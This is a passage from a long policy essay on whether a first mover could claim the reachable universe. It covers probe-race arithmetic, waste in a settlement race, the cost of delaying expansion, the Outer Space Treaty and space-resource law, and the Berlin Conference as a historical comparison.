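Even an instantaneous launch might not win. Suppose the first mover's probes travel at speed v₁, and a rival's probes leave T years later at a higher speed v₂. The first probes take d/v₁ years to cover a distance d. The rival's get there d/v₂ years after leaving, or T + d/v₂ years after the first launch. They arrive together when

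d/v₁ = T + d/v₂, which gives d = v₁v₂T / (v₂ − v₁).

If the speeds are fractions of the speed of light and T is in years, d is in light years. The first mover reaches everything closer than d before its rival does, and the rival is first to reach everything farther away.

*A rival that leaves 100 years later*

| First mover's speed | Rival's speed | Overtaking distance | Rival's lead on reaching Andromeda |
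|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80c | 0.99c | 417 light years | About 600,000 years |
| 0.99c | 0.999c | About 11,000 light years | About 22,650 years |

In the first case, the first mover would reach roughly a million stars before its rival, out of at least 10²¹. In the second, it would reach much of our part of the Milky Way first, but its rival would overtake it less than half a percent of the way to Andromeda. The formula ignores the expansion of the universe, which matters over billions of light years and gives faster probes a further advantage.

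*SETI in 2022* (2024), a review of research on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, describes an argument by a researcher named Smith that the first probe to arrive at a star might be the most advanced one. In *Space races* (2018), Sandberg calculates how long it makes sense to wait for better technology. For a target a billion light years away, a speed gain of a billionth of the speed of light makes up for a year's delay. Sensible competitors might all wait until their probes had stopped getting faster.

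In that case, wealth would matter more than the launch date. A group with more resources can send the same probes to the same places and use the extra energy to make them faster. The poorer group could send fewer, faster probes to a handful of galaxies, but the richer group could do the same if it knew which galaxies they were.

Sandberg's equations show how much wealth could help in a race, assuming both groups can turn matter into energy perfectly. If a group makes a tenth of its mass into probes and uses the rest to accelerate them, they travel at 99.5% of the speed of light. If a group five times as rich launches the same probes, they travel at 99.98%. Leaving aside the extra fuel needed to stop, the richer group's probes would reach Andromeda about 12,000 years sooner, so they could leave 10,000 years later and still arrive first.

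A slower group can also overtake a faster one by gathering resources on the way. In one of Sandberg's examples, the leader has 80% of the solar system's resources and reaches a target 200 light years away in 240 years. Its rival can manage only 55% of the speed of light, so a direct trip would take it 361 years. But if the rival first settles nearby stars and uses their resources to launch faster probes, it can arrive in 214 years. To win, it has to spend at least seven years and no more than 40 gathering resources. The leader could have prevented this by doing the same. Over longer distances, stopping to refuel also helps because the expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. A probe at half the speed of light that stopped every billion years to speed up again would get 86% farther than one that only coasted.

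This changes if probes have a practical speed limit. Gas between the stars hits the front of a fast probe and heats it. Sandberg calculates that a cube a metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of the speed of light, though a long, thin probe could go faster. Extra energy can't push a probe past the limit, so nobody could overtake an earlier probe already travelling at it. But the first mover would have to be very close to the limit. With a century's head start, its probes would reach Andromeda before a rival's only if they were slower by less than about 0.004% of the speed of light.

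This gives the weaker group a reason to launch early and secretly, since it expects to lose if everyone waits. So the first launch might well come from a group that was losing the race in the solar system.

Olson models rivals that start much farther apart. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, Olson (2015) has civilisations appear at random and spread outwards like bubbles in boiling water. In his main example, a very early civilisation ends up with hundreds of times as much space as one that starts today. A civilisation that spreads ten times faster also takes as much space as a thousand slower ones. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2016) finds that when you can already see another civilisation expanding, a higher speed limit helps you only up to a point. Beyond that, the other side's head start outweighs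 the benefit, presumably because its frontier follows close behind the light by which you see it.

These civilisations may start billions of years apart, so the numbers don't apply to two countries on Earth. Olson also assumes that technology has stopped improving by the time anyone expands, and that nobody ever retakes a settled region. Because he assumes that possession is permanent, his models aren't evidence that it would be.

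### Would the first to arrive keep what they reached?

Sandberg makes the same assumption because settlers who were losing could destroy what the invader came for, a reason Ćirković also gives. That threat would deter an invader who wanted resources, but not one who wanted to get rid of the settlers or who thought they were torturing people.

Invaders also have to stop. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an essay pointing out that an invasion fleet can't rely on friendly equipment at its destination to slow it down. It has to carry its own braking fuel, and the launch has to accelerate that fuel too. How much this helps defenders depends on the rocket. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fission-powered fleet moving at half the speed of light would need about a million tons at launch for every ton that arrived, while an antimatter-powered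 fleet would need less than three. Missiles don't have to stop, so an attacker might destroy a settlement it couldn't capture. A Dyson swarm could be an especially easy target if its huge, thin collectors couldn't dodge.

It is plausible, but far from established, that defenders would have the advantage in a space war. The essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* opens with a warning that its author is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about specific points. The three-stages post guesses that a star system with a complete swarm could hold off an attacker using five times as much energy, and perhaps 20 times as much. But for roughly the first 20 years, before the settlers had even a primitive swarm, a second group of spacecraft might well defeat them.

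That makes the gap between arrivals very important. Two groups that arrived within a few years of each other might fight on nearly equal terms, but a group that arrived thousands of years before the other would have plenty of time to prepare. However, the first group to arrive might not be the first to launch. In the example with speeds of 0.99c and 0.999c, the rival would have been in Andromeda for more than 22,000 years when the first mover's probes arrived, so defence dominance would protect the rival.

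Reaching a galaxy is also much easier than occupying it. Suppose the first mover's single probe reaches the centre of a galaxy 100,000 light years across, and 10,000 years later a rival's fleet arrives in every part of it at once. Even at almost the speed of light, the first mover's descendants could have spread over only about 4% of the galaxy's disc. The rival would get the rest, though it would have to launch far more probes. Olson finds a similar trade-off between speed and settling time. In a crowded universe, a civilisation that starts late and expands at 50% of the speed of light can end up with more territory than a civilisation expanding at 52%, if the slower one occupies each region in 10 million years and the faster one takes 100 million.

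Even a group that lost nearly everywhere might get a probe to one overlooked star and spread from there to neighbouring stars. If defenders have the advantage, the winner might never be able to remove that group. A strong defence helps each party keep what it has, which also makes it harder for one party to end up with everything.

### Would the probes still serve their founder?

The founder could not supervise settlements millions of light years away, so keeping the universe would require the probes to continue pursuing the founder's original goals.

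Armstrong and Sandberg think keeping the colonies' aims from changing is easier than it sounds. If settlers spread in short hops, there could be an enormous number of generations between the founder and the last colony, and the aims could change in each one. But if nearly all the probes come directly from the Sun, there may be only two generations. A single decision-maker could program the probes, and that programming might then be impossible to change.

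Two generations of launches could still lead to billions of years of independent life. Error correction may stop software from changing by accident, but settlers who met unexpected problems would need some freedom to learn and change their plans. A mutation could also become common because it helped probes spread. *SETI in 2022* mentions a paper on whether mutations would stop self-replicating probes from multiplying, which argues that a very successful mutant would replace the earlier probes and carry on. The universe would then still fill up, possibly with something the founder would have hated.

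### What permanent control would take

For a first mover to keep the reachable universe, all of the following would have to be true:

1. Nobody destroys or takes over its launch industry before the probes leave.
2. Its probes are about as fast as any that rivals send later, or it stays rich enough to send the faster ones itself.
3. The probes reach enough stars in each galaxy before anyone else does.
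4. They can hold those stars against later arrivals, including ones with better technology.
5. They still serve the founder's aims billions of years later.

If each of these five conditions had an independent 80% chance of being true, all five would be true only about a third of the time. The 80% figure is invented, and the conditions are not really independent, but someone could think each one likely and still reasonably doubt that the first mover would keep everything.

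The argument for a moratorium could hold even if the first to launch did not keep the universe, because expansion could still be irreversible. If three rivals split the galaxies between them, or if the probes drifted far from their founder's aims, people who had stayed at home would still find those galaxies occupied and probably well defended.

A party that controlled the Sun could meet the first two conditions much more easily, because it could protect its own launchers and prevent anyone else from sending faster probes. A party that launched first while equally strong rivals were still building would probably fail the second condition. The most important race may therefore be the one for the solar system, and a ban that covered only launches to other stars would not stop it.

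## What a race would waste and what waiting would cost

Parties that raced for the Sun or the stars might use up much of what they were competing for in order to win it. Waiting would avoid that waste, but galaxies would move out of reach in the meantime. The loss from waiting is much easier to estimate than the loss from racing.

### How settlers could burn what they find

Hanson wrote *Burning the Cosmic Commons* partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. He pictures space as nearly empty except for scattered "oases", such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis, grows into a colony and sends out more seeds. Hanson assumes nobody enforces property rights over unsettled oases, so whoever lands first keeps them. He also assumes colonists have varied aims, colonies act independently, technology has stopped improving, and expansion has gone on long enough for the fastest settlers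 to dominate the frontier.

In a simplified form of his model, the average number of a colony's seeds that survive to reach the next oasis is

G = R / (C × A),

where R is what the colony has to spend when it launches, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. A colony that stays longer has more to spend but loses time. Faster seeds cost more, and longer trips kill more of them. Colonists at the frontier choose whatever gives them the highest average speed, counting stops as well as flights, while keeping G at 1 or above.

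Hanson finds that G at the frontier falls to exactly 1. If a colony could expect two of its seeds to survive, its descendants could give up the second survivor to leave a little earlier or fly a little faster, and so pull ahead of everyone else without dying out. Colonies that did not do this would start to find the oases they were heading for already taken. Only colonists who turn every surplus into speed therefore stay in front. Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* similarly argues that others come to outnumber colonists who travel too slowly or linger too long.

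A race could waste an enormous amount of resources. Suppose every light year of a trip is equally dangerous and only one seed in a trillion survives. Making a seed twice as tough would improve its odds to one in a million, the same as halving the distance. Colonists would therefore use up to a million times as many resources to make each tougher seed. Almost all of a colony's capital would go into seeds, and the few colonists who stayed behind would want to follow as soon as they could rather than build a lasting civilisation.

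The racers would still leave some resources behind. Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the thick trunks, because settlers in a hurry have no use for resources that take a long time to exploit. Those might include most starlight and most of the matter in stars. Slower settlers with other aims could later use what was left, but if they travelled at 79% of the first wave's speed, they would reach only about half as much space.

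In Hanson's model of a race to colonize space, colonies generally launch only after their local growth has begun to slow, because until then they gain more by growing where they are. People who wanted to win such a race would therefore stay in the solar system while their industry was still doubling quickly, and compete for the Sun first.

### How much would really burn?

Hanson's model depends on there being many generations of settlers, because the fastest take over gradually. Sandberg points out that the colonists in the model make short hops, and that selection would have much less time to work if most probes came straight from the Sun. On a mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that the pressure to hurry might apply only at the borders between competing regions and leave their interiors almost untouched. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, replied that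 he doubted the interiors would stay untouched for very long, but that someone would have to model it to find out.

Settlers who relied on starlight could also use a star's energy only as fast as it shone. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, so capturing all its light for a century to power launches would use a fifty-millionth of what remained. To waste most of a star quickly, settlers would need another way to get energy out of matter. One possibility is dropping the matter into a black hole. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while Ord says this method would convert 5.7%.

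Extra fuel also adds less and less speed. By Sandberg's equations, a group that burned 90% of its mass would reach 99.5% of the speed of light, and one that burned 99% would reach 99.995%. The second group would get to Andromeda about 12,500 years sooner, but with a tenth as much mass. A group that cared only about arriving first might accept that. Once probes were as fast as dust and heat allowed, Sandberg expects groups might start gambling on probes that would probably fail.

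Even Forethought, which wants rules against racing, admits that it is "pretty unclear how significant this waste would be", because nobody knows whether settlers could quickly harvest most of a star's energy. A race could waste anywhere from almost none to most of the resources the racers reach.

### Values that win by consuming

Racers who want galaxies for some further purpose all lose by burning them, so they all have a reason to agree on a speed limit. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that our descendants' behaviour at the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. His 1998 result assumes that they don't coordinate. An agreement enforceable before any probes left would remove the pressure that drives that result.

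Settlers with "locust" values, who want to spread and consume for its own sake, would not want such an agreement, because there is nothing to offer them in return for slowing down. Even a settler whose only aim is to make paperclips would welcome a deal to burn less matter, since that would leave more to use at the end.

Decent settlers could keep up with locusts by racing just as hard and postponing everything else they cared about until they had secured their galaxies. They would then have billions of years to enjoy them, so they would lose very little by waiting. This stops working if the fastest strategy uses up the galaxies themselves, because decent settlers would then have to fall behind or destroy what they were racing for. They might also be at a disadvantage if they refused to lie or steal, had fragile human bodies to protect, or wanted to stop and check that they were doing the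 right thing.

A universe full of locusts might not be worthless. Locusts would have to design spacecraft and outwit rivals, and perhaps anything that intelligent is conscious. But even if they were conscious, they might not be happy, since winning a race doesn't require happiness.

How much locusts could take depends on whether other settlers could defend themselves. If there were an 80% chance that they could, and locusts would otherwise take everything, the expected loss from unrestrained locusts would be about 20% of the future's value. That is a strong reason to stop locusts from launching. But anyone with the power to decide who counts as a locust could also use that power against ordinary rivals.

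### What a year of waiting loses

The reachable universe now has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume scales with the cube of the radius, so the share of volume lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one in 5 billion. The loss is about three galaxies a year by his unrounded count.

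| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.0000018% | 320 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00018% | 32,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.018% | 3.2 million |

Losing 1% would take about 50 million years. Slower probes reach fewer galaxies to begin with, but delay costs them almost the same share.

With these figures, we can compare the two losses even though nobody knows how much a race would waste. Wasting one millionth of what the racers won would be as bad as waiting 5,500 years, and wasting 1% would be as bad as waiting about 55 million years.

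The absolute losses from waiting are still enormous. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, which he assumes contains 10¹³ stars. He estimates that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The supercluster could therefore support 10³⁸ simulated people at once. If each lived for a century, every second of delay would mean about 10²⁹ fewer lives. Even if each star supported only ten billion biological humans, the loss would exceed ten trillion lives per second of delay.

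Bostrom nevertheless concludes that people who want as many good lives as possible should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what they could support, while extinction loses all of it. He uses "existential risk" to mean the risk of extinction or of another disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and he calculates that reducing it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now often use his phrase for the loss from failed or flawed expansion. That is a different and much larger loss than the one he calculated.

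Bostrom's ten million years is shorter than Ord's figures would imply because Bostrom also counts the energy wasted while galaxies are unused. If a galaxy is useful for a billion years, leaving it unused for ten million loses 1% of its value. Ord points out that this loss might be much smaller if settlers could extract a reasonable fraction of the energy in ordinary matter, since the starlight lost before they arrived would be tiny by comparison. They might also want to save the energy, because computers can in principle use less of it for the same computation in a colder universe. In 500 billion years, the same energy might support a trillion times as much computation, although Ord warns that other limits could apply first.

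### How long a delay is worth it

Suppose that the chance of a good outcome is p if expansion starts now and p + g if it starts t years later. If each year of delay loses a share L of the reachable universe, waiting is worthwhile as long as

(p + g)(1 − Lt) > p, which gives t < g / (L(p + g)).

The table takes L as one part in 5.5 billion and g as one percentage point.

| Chance of a good outcome now | Chance after waiting | Longest worthwhile delay |
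|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 500 million years |
| 50% | 51% | 110 million years |
| 99% | 100% | 55 million years |

An extra percentage point in the chance of a good outcome justifies a longer wait when that chance is low, because the proportional improvement is bigger. From a starting chance of 50%, a century's delay would be worthwhile if it raised that chance by one in 110 million. The calculation also treats twice as many galaxies as twice as good. Someone who thinks the last few million galaxies add little would lose even less by waiting.

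### What the sum leaves out

The result is very different if people might die out while they wait. The next table uses the same assumption that waiting raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51%, but adds a steady risk of extinction that people would eliminate by settling other stars immediately.

| Risk of extinction while waiting | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|
| None | 110 million years |
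| 1 in 100 million per year | 1.9 million years |
| 0.1% per century | 2,000 years |
| 1% per century | 200 years |

The second row uses the asteroid risk that Ćirković cites. Even that tiny risk matters far more than the loss of galaxies moving out of reach, and a risk of 1% per century would limit the wait to about two centuries.

But these limits apply only to risks that settling other stars would remove. A hostile superintelligence could follow settlers anywhere, and habitats within the solar system would protect people from many of the other dangers. A moratorium that allowed such habitats might therefore add very little risk, but banning people from leaving Earth at all could become too dangerous within a few centuries.

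The ban might also become permanent. Suppose a ban would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51%, but a permanent one would lose nearly everything. Then a 2% chance of the ban becoming permanent would cancel the benefit, however short the planned delay. For a moratorium of a few decades, this is a much bigger worry than the hundred or so galaxies lost to the delay.

Bostrom considers the view that our duties are mainly to people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. On that view, sudden extinction would be bad mainly because it would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each person alive, a disaster on roughly the same scale as poverty and disease. But if advanced technology might let some of these people live long enough to enjoy the galaxies, they would have a great deal to gain from speed and a great deal to lose from a catastrophe. Bostrom thinks that someone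 with this view would have to balance the two. A plan that took two centuries would come too late for nearly everyone now living.

About 60 million people die each year, so a rule that delayed life-extending medicine by a decade could lead to about 600 million deaths. A rule against sending probes to other galaxies would not have to delay medicine. The growth that could help people now would come from industry on Earth and perhaps elsewhere in the solar system, whereas nothing could come back from Andromeda for five million years. The interests of people alive today are therefore a serious objection to restricting the wider economy, but hardly count against a ban on distant launches.

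### Rivals from elsewhere

All these figures assume that no alien civilisation will reach the same space. Hanson and three colleagues (2021) argue that some will in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They calculate that humans appeared surprisingly early in the universe's history. They suggest this is because "grabby" civilisations spread quickly and prevent newcomers from evolving in the space they take, so a species like ours had to appear early or not at all. They estimate that such civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and that we could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

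If they are right, each year of waiting loses more territory. Suppose that our settlers and the aliens travel at the same speed and approach each other from opposite sides of an empty region. If our settlers leave a year late, the aliens advance during that year and the two sides divide what remains, so they meet half a year's travel closer to our side. If aliens surround us, and we ignore the expansion of the universe, each year of delay would lose between one part in 130 million and one part in 1.3 billion of our eventual territory, roughly four to forty times Ord's figure. The longest delay worth accepting for a rise from 50% to 51% would fall from 110 million years to between 2.6 million and 26 million, still longer than the million-year reflection that MacAskill once mentioned.

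A simpler explanation for why we see no signs of aliens is that life is extremely rare. If the aliens do exist, they might make as good use of the galaxies they take as we would.

A moratorium could include a rule for lifting it if astronomers saw aliens approaching, but the warning would come late. As Ord explains, a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light has already covered half the distance to us by the time its light first reaches us. If it started a billion light years away and expanded at 99% of the speed of light, it would arrive about ten million years after astronomers could first see it. That would be ample time to launch probes, but the aliens would already hold nearly everything in that direction.

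## What the Outer Space Treaty forbids and leaves open

Governments would have little need for a moratorium if existing law already stopped a first mover from taking the universe. The closest existing law is the Outer Space Treaty, which came into force in October 1967. It has 118 member states (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026, *The Outer Space Treaty Won’t Save Us From Ourselves*), including all the major spacefaring countries. The treaty has no outer boundary, so it applies to Andromeda as much as to the Moon. But its negotiators were thinking about national claims to the Moon and nuclear weapons in orbit, and they set no limit on how much of space anyone may use.

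### The articles that matter in a race

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty makes outer space "free for exploration and use by all States" (United Nations 2002), so a country needs nobody else's permission to land on an asteroid. It also requires states to use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries". That requirement is probably the best basis for MacAskill's hope that governments will come to read the treaty as a ban on "seizers keepers" grabs, since a country could hardly claim that taking nearly everything was in everyone else's interests. But spacefaring governments have not treated the phrase as a duty to share. In 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on space cooperation that left each state free to decide how it takes part.

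Article II bars "national appropriation" of space and celestial bodies, including "by means of use or occupation". On Earth, states have often gained territory by occupying and governing it for long enough. Article II rules this out in space, so a country that ran a base on Mars for 200 years would still not own the ground beneath it. Some people think the word "national" leaves private owners free to claim what governments can't, and the American entrepreneur Dennis Hope began selling plots on the Moon in 1980. The usual reply is that private property in land depends on a government to recognise and protect it, and a government that recognised a citizen's title to Mars would be helping to appropriate Mars.

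Under Article VI, states are responsible for what their companies do in space. A private mission needs "authorization and continuing supervision" from "the appropriate State Party", but the treaty doesn't define which state is appropriate. If a company has its headquarters in one country, its owners in a second and its launch pad in a third, each government could say that another is responsible. In 2018, the American start-up Swarm Technologies launched four satellites from India after US regulators had refused permission, fearing that the satellites were too small to track reliably. Swarm later paid $900,000 to settle the case. A penalty of that size would not deter anyone who expected to gain a galaxy. The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan think the US government is now yielding to private launch companies on supervision. The United States accounted for more than half of all launches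 to low Earth orbit in 2025.

Under Article VIII, whoever owns a spacecraft or a building still owns it on another world, even though nobody can own the ground it stands on.

Article IX requires "due regard" for the interests of other members. A state that expects its plans to cause "potentially harmful interference" with their peaceful activities must consult them first, but after the talks it can go ahead even if everyone objects. The duty to consult also covers only existing activities, so it doesn't protect a country that hopes to start mining in 20 years.

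Article XVI lets any member leave on one year's written notice. If a leading state's industry doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold before its withdrawal took effect, though its rivals would at least have been warned. Many lawyers also think the ban on appropriation has become customary law, which binds even states outside the treaty, so leaving might not make a claim to the Moon lawful.

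### Who owns what a miner digs up?

Article II clearly bars a country from owning an asteroid, but lawyers disagree about whether it also bars anyone from owning metal mined from one.

People who think mining is lawful point out that Article I allows states to use space and that it is hard to use ice or metal without consuming it. They compare space to the high seas, which no country owns but where fishing crews own what they catch. They can also point to what states have done. American astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of Moon rock, which the United States treats as its property. In 1993, a buyer at Sotheby's paid $442,500 for about a fifth of a gram of lunar soil that a Soviet probe had collected. In 2020, NASA agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from several companies, in one case for $1, partly to set a precedent for such sales.

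Opponents reply that if a state can't appropriate space "by means of use", the freedom to use it can't include a right to keep whatever one takes. They think a few hundred kilograms of scientific samples show very little about commercial mines. The comparison with fishing is weak, because fish breed and the law of the sea expressly allows states to fish, while the Outer Space Treaty has no clause about mining. An asteroid ten metres across weighs only about a thousand tons, and if a miner takes all of it, no territory remains to distinguish from the material.

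Whether extraction counts as appropriation matters most in a race for the solar system. If extracted material never counts as territory, a first mover could take Mercury apart one load at a time without appropriating a planet, which would make Article II almost meaningless. But if all extraction were appropriation, astronauts couldn't lawfully melt lunar ice to drink, which seems equally hard to believe. The most sensible reading is probably that mining is lawful until it shuts others out or uses up the place, but the treaty doesn't define that threshold.

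### National laws and the Artemis Accords

In 2015 the United States passed an act that lets Americans own, use and sell space resources they extract commercially. Congress declared in the act that the country was not thereby claiming any celestial body. Luxembourg's 2017 law also lets people own space resources, and requires a company to get the government's permission for each mission. The company must be based in Luxembourg, but its owners can be foreign, which suited a small country that hoped to attract the industry. The United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed space resource laws too.

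One country's law can't change what the treaty means for everyone else, but lawyers interpret treaties partly by what the members do and whether other members accept it. *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, a set of course notes on space law, describes the treaty as leaving many operational details to state practice. The countries that mine first could therefore get the best sites and also shape the rules on mining.

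The US-led Artemis Accords support the American reading, since governments that sign them affirm that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. NASA (2026) counted 76 signatories in September and has since reported that Vietnam became the 78th. International Business Times' *Who Owns the Moon?* reports critics' complaint that the Accords go against the spirit of the treaty and bypass the United Nations. Neither China nor Russia has signed, but that doesn't mean they oppose mining. TASS's *Russia may begin exploration and development of Moon resources after 2036* describes a draft decree by the Russian space agency that would make lunar and asteroid resources a priority after 2036.

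The Artemis Accords are weaker than the number of signatories makes them look. *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026) explains that they are non-binding and apply only to governments' civil activities. They don't cover companies or national security activities, where a race would probably start.

The Accords also provide for "safety zones" around operations, where other countries should coordinate with the operator before doing anything that might interfere. These zones are justified because a rocket landing on the Moon throws out dust fast enough to damage nearby equipment. They are supposed to be temporary and to respect everyone's right of access, but Barentine and Venkatesan expect the treaty's wording to favour whoever arrives first. Early arrivals tend to take the best sites, and later ones are limited to places and activities that don't interfere with them.

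Self-copying machines would make this much worse. If every mining site had a safety zone with a radius of ten kilometres, about 120,000 zones would have an area equal to the Moon's whole surface. Machines that doubled the number of sites every month could go from one site to 120,000 in 17 months. Each zone is supposed to end when the work does, but machines that kept expanding might never finish.

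### The talks at the United Nations

A UN working group has been trying to agree on principles for space resources. *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, a page from the UN's space office (UNOOSA), sets out a five-year plan that ends in 2027. The group's parent committee must then approve the principles by consensus, after which the General Assembly might adopt them as a resolution, which would not normally be binding.

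The group's chair and vice-chair, Freeland and Ahmed (2025), put the proposals that lacked a common understanding in a separate part of their *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*. One says that extraction isn't inherently appropriation, and another would allow temporary safety zones, so the delegates had not settled either of the main questions raised by the Accords. The clause on extraction was still in dispute that October, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025). Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025) also reports disagreements about how to share benefits and license private companies.

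In the United Nations' *Outer Space* transcript of the group's April 2026 session, Freeland promises a consolidated draft by early September and up to six more meetings before the next session, with the aim of reaching consensus by 2027.

The July 2025 draft would require states to give due regard to countries that can't yet use space resources but may want to later. Delegates broadly accepted this idea in general terms. It could matter a great deal to latecomers because it would correct Article IX's bias towards states that are already active, though it wouldn't give latecomers a veto or reserve anything for them. One member also proposed considering a special international body to ensure that states follow the rules, but the group had not yet discussed this in detail.

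### An asteroid, the Sun and another star

The table applies the treaty to three cases. Some of the answers depend on interpretation, since no court has ruled on any of the cases.

| Case | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company mines an asteroid | Mining without a state's authorisation, or acquiring title to the asteroid | Owning the ore, or using up the whole asteroid | Landing, exploring and setting up equipment |
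| A state captures a large share of sunlight | Claiming the Sun or the orbits around it | How large a share amounts to appropriation | Collecting sunlight in modest amounts |
| A private probe settles another star | Launching without a state's authorisation, or acquiring title to the star | Whether any state can authorise a probe it can't supervise | Probably a one-off scientific visit |

The asteroid case is the least worrying because there are millions of asteroids, and a company that mined one would leave plenty for everyone else. The company's main legal problem would arise if it tried to sell the metal in a country whose courts didn't recognize its ownership.

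Satellites have collected sunlight since 1958, and doing so leaves the Sun unchanged. But capturing even 1% of the Sun's output would give a state about 190 billion times as much power as humanity now uses. The principles under discussion at the UN might not cover this, because bracketed wording in Freeland and Ahmed's draft excludes solar energy from the definition of space resources. The state couldn't own the orbits its collectors occupied. When several equatorial countries claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above them in 1976, other governments rejected the claims as contrary to the treaty. But the state could fill an orbit with collectors without claiming to own it.

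Governments could manage such a resource as they manage radio frequencies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, governs the use of frequencies and the associated satellite orbits under a binding treaty. According to Global Times' *ITU adopts first-ever resolution on spectrum use for lunar exploration* (2026), ten countries have already filed for frequencies for projects on or around the Moon. No one runs a similar system for sunlight. A state about to shade another country's collectors would still have to consult that country first, but a country with no collectors yet would have little to complain about. The leader could also leave the Earth's sunlight alone and give up almost nothing.

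A better legal objection might be to how the state gets its materials. Taking Mercury apart to build the swarm would end "free access to all areas" of the planet, and it is hard to think of a clearer case of appropriation by use. Freeland and Ahmed's draft includes a proposal to avoid "the destruction of a celestial body", but that proposal is also in the part on which there is no common understanding. A state that used many small asteroids instead would be harder to accuse of breaking the treaty, though taking them whole would raise the same question on a smaller scale.

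A state must supervise a private company that sends a probe to another star, but it would wait years for news from even the nearest star and could never hear from most of the galaxies that fast probes might reach. One could argue that no state can lawfully authorise a private probe it will never be able to supervise. This seems to be the strongest argument that the treaty already restricts interstellar settlement. One reply is that a state could supervise the probe beforehand, by inspecting its design and programming. The argument also applies only to private missions. Governments can send probes beyond their own control, as NASA did with the two Voyagers, which are now in interstellar space and will eventually stop transmitting.

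A state keeps jurisdiction over a spacecraft that it launched and registered, but a copy that a probe builds from rock at another star was never launched from Earth. Freeland and Ahmed list the registration of objects built in space from space resources as a possible subject for future rules, which suggests that existing law doesn't clearly cover it. It is also unclear how the treaty would apply to an AI system that launched itself. The system might count as a "non-governmental entity" and need a licence, but the drafters clearly had human organisations in mind.

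Article VII makes a launching state liable for damage, but only to other parties to the treaty or their people and companies. If a probe turned an uninhabited star system into factories, nobody would have suffered the kind of damage for which states normally pay compensation, though people who might have settled there later would lose out.

### Taking most of the Sun without breaking the treaty

A country a year ahead in AI and robotics might never need to break the treaty openly. It could authorise its companies to mine asteroids while announcing that it claimed no territory. It could set up a safety zone around each site, consult any government that complained, and keep mining. The mines would supply material for solar collectors, which would belong to whoever built them, and the collectors would power more mines. Eventually the country would have most of the Sun's energy, though everyone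 else would remain free to use the rest.

Lawyers could argue that use had at some point become appropriation, but they would have to identify that point, and no court has automatic authority to rule on it. An expansion moratorium would avoid this difficulty because its limit would apply whether or not anyone claimed ownership.

A leader that didn't care about the law would have even less trouble. Barentine and Venkatesan say the treaty has neither "real enforcement teeth" nor a mechanism for definitively resolving disputes, though they still think it is the best option so far. Article XII lets members visit one another's stations on celestial bodies, but it doesn't mention collectors floating in open space, which would make up most of a Dyson swarm.

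The other members also could not turn the treaty into a moratorium by outvoting the leading country. Under Article XV, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so a majority could agree to stop expanding while the country most likely to expand remained free to continue. The 1979 Moon Agreement, which calls for an international regime to manage resources, has the same weakness because no major space power has joined it.

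The ban on appropriation would still help governments that wanted to resolve the claims later. Because nobody can lawfully own a galaxy now, an agreement to divide the universe or hold it in reserve wouldn't have to take away anyone's recognised title. But first movers would own their machines, and by then those machines might occupy most of what the parties wanted to divide.

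## Berlin and Antarctica: rules that reward occupation and rules that freeze claims

Machines that occupied most of the solar system would give their owner a big advantage in any later negotiation, even if nobody legally owned those places. How much countries hurry to gain that advantage depends partly on how claims are decided, and governments have tried opposite rules on Earth. At Berlin in 1885, European powers agreed that a country occupying new land on the African coast had to establish real authority there. In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, twelve governments agreed that nothing anyone did in Antarctica would strengthen a claim to it. Within 30 years of the Berlin agreement, Europeans ruled nearly all of Africa, whereas no additional country has claimed any of Antarctica since the treaty took effect. The rules may explain part of that difference, but Africa also offered far more to anyone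 who seized it.

### What the powers agreed at Berlin

In 1870, European states formally controlled about 10% of Africa. They were competing for much more of it by 1884, when the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, invited them to a conference in Berlin. Representatives of 14 states, including the United States and the Ottoman Empire, met from November 1884 to February 1885. They wanted free trade in the Congo basin, free navigation on the Congo and Niger rivers, and a way to avoid quarrels over future seizures of land.

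Only two of the 38 articles in the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa* set conditions for claiming land. Article 34 required a country that took new territory on the African coast, or declared a protectorate there, to notify the other signatories so that they could make their own claims. Article 35 required it to establish enough authority in the places it occupied to protect existing rights and any agreed freedom of trade and transit. Lawyers call this principle effective occupation, under which a territorial claim counts only if the claimant exercises real authority there. The historian Wang writes in *The Conference of Berlin and British 'New' Imperialism, 1884-85* that before the conference, almost any symbolic act, such as raising a flag, had been enough, and countries had used such acts to claim enormous areas.

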